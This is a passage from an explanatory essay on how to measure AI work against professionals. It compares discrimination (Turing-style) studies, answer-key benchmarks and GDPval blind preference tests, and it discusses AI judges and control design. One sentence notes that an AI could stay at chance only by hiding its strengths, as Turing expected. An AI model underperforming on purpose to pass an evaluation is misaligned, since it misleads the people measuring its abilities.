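$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

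The absolute value is the problem, because it throws away the sign.

| Quality of AI work compared with human work | Accuracy of a judge who knows which is better | Accuracy of a judge who assumes the worse work is the AI's | Share who prefer the AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations worse | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 1 worse | 76% | 76% | 24% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 better | 76% | 24% | 76% |
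| 2 better | 92% | 8% | 92% |

As an AI improves from far below human level, judges' accuracy falls to 50%, then rises again if they know what quality to expect. An accuracy of 76% could therefore mean that the AI is much worse than the professionals or much better. If judges assume that AI work is inferior, their accuracy drops below 50% once the AI surpasses the professionals. The CaBot panel's 26% is about what such judges would score against an AI nearly one standard deviation better than the experts, though the physicians' answers surely depended on style as well as quality. The last column rises steadily, so asking judges which work is better can track an AI's progress past human level.

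To stay at 50%, an AI would have to hide its strengths, as Turing expected his machine to do in arithmetic. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) cites critics who argued as early as 1981 that success in Turing's game reflects human cultural or stylistic patterns rather than general capability.

### Scoring against a known answer

When a task has a right answer, researchers can check the AI's work directly. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes several current benchmarks that do this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks and uses a test suite to check the results. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 hard questions and uses a language model to check whether each answer matches the key. AA-Omniscience separately scores how often a model is right and how often it makes things up.

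Scoring against an answer key doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an AI sounds like, and it can show that a model does better than the experts. It stops being informative near a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

The larger limit is that most professional work has no answer key. A list of diagnoses is right or wrong, but there are many good ways to explain a diagnosis or write a legal brief.

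### Asking which work is better

For work of that kind, researchers can ask professionals which of two pieces they would rather have. The largest such test is OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and each went through about five rounds of human review.

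For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human product with a model's, without labels, and judged whether the model's was better, as good or worse. Each comparison took more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% is slightly below parity, because every tie counts for the model. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, a model with as many wins as losses would score 55%. Models have since gone well past that point. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A discrimination study of the same products would not have shown this improvement, whether experts found them easier or harder to tell from human work than before.

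OpenAI's later launch results are harder to compare with human performance. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test, which uses Elo, a chess rating system that turns wins and losses into one number per player. GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 1,748 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494, so on the usual scale Sol would win about 81% of comparisons between the two. An Elo rating has no upper limit, but 1,748 by itself does not show how Sol compares with a lawyer or a nurse. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, do not include GDPval.

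A preference also combines qualities that a client might want to judge separately. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, but Claude came first overall. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its files removed the squares and raised its win rate by five points, so some of the measured gap between GPT-5 and the professionals evidently had little to do with professional knowledge. Graders can also overlook mistakes in a polished document, as some of the API experts seem to have done. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

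GDPval shares some limits of discrimination studies. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the model gets the full context in the request and one attempt, whereas a lawyer would talk to the client and revise the brief. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

Human graders are expensive, so some researchers replace them with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval products. Three AI judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with each other. But this is weak evidence that the AI judges are right, because they can share preferences. In the physics study, AI judges scored AI proposals about a point higher than the physicists did.

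There is also some evidence on whether GDPval scores predict anything outside the test. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business departments tended to increase their use of the strongest models faster when GPT-5.6 had improved more on their tasks. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the link could be fairly strong or absent. Discrimination rates need the same kind of check, because a measure of competence should predict something outside the test.

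| Measure | What a good result establishes | Can it show that the AI is better than experts? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination study | These judges could not recognise the AI's work | No | Anything the judges did not notice or check |
| Known answer | The answers are right | Yes, up to a perfect score | Work with no single right answer |
| Blind preference | Professionals would rather have the AI's work | Yes | Mistakes that graders overlook |
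| Point-by-point rating | Which claims are right, and which matter | Yes | Omissions and repetition, unless researchers measure them separately |

### What discrimination studies are good for

Discrimination studies have two advantages over the other measures. They need no answer key, so researchers can run them on poems or research proposals, where nobody knows the right answer. They also take less time, since a judge can label an abstract in a few minutes, while rating AI reviews took 469 hours.

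These tests can also show whether another study was effectively blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and they warn that graders may have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Asking graders to identify the source would show how often these traits revealed it.

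For some purposes the rate itself is what people want to know. An editor or examiner who worries about undisclosed AI work needs to know how easily it fools people like them, whatever its quality. *Cultural Competence in Context* makes a broader case for running such tests in different parts of society, to find out where people can still tell humans from machines. Gonçalves lists six common criticisms of the Turing test, including that it encourages fooling people, and calls all six unfair to Turing.

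If judges give reasons, a high detection rate can also help researchers find real faults in the AI's work. The physicists suspected AI when they saw unrealistic timelines and irrelevant tools, either of which would harm a real project. Other reasons, such as a character called Emily, have nothing to do with quality. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers can ask a second group, who don't know AI was involved, whether these features make the work worse.

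### When a near-chance rate is evidence of competence

A near-chance rate can be good evidence that an AI works at expert level, but only if the study is designed to test this. The most useful addition would be a control, in which researchers mix in work they know to be bad, such as items with planted errors or the output of a much weaker model, and see whether the judges pick it out. If the judges recognise 85% of the bad items but do no better than chance on the AI's work, the near-chance rate is informative. Colby's random version of PARRY was such a control, and the judges failed to spot it.

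For the rates to track competence, the judges need experience with both the subject and AI text, and the time and tools to check what they read. They should be able to run code, and to consult the paper when they judge a peer review of it. The quality of the human work needs an independent check, because otherwise the AI may only have matched mediocre work. The AI's items should be its first outputs on a random sample of ordinary tasks, including hard ones, and nobody should discard the failures. The AI's role should also demand competence, which PARRY's role as a paranoid patient did not.

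The study also has to be large. If a ten-point difference in error rates would matter, the bound for the ideal judge means researchers need an equivalence test with a five-point margin, which takes about 860 independent judgments.

A blind test supports conclusions only about the finished work. It is stronger evidence of competence in tasks where the text is the whole product, such as a translation or a short summary that judges can compare with the original, than in tasks where the professional must also ask questions, revise, or take responsibility for the result. Judges also assess each piece separately, so an AI could pass and still give a hundred clients the same idea.

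None of the expert panels described so far met all these conditions. Meeting them requires checking the human work, planting errors and having judges verify claims. A team that did this would have most of what it needs to report error rates for both the AI and the professionals.
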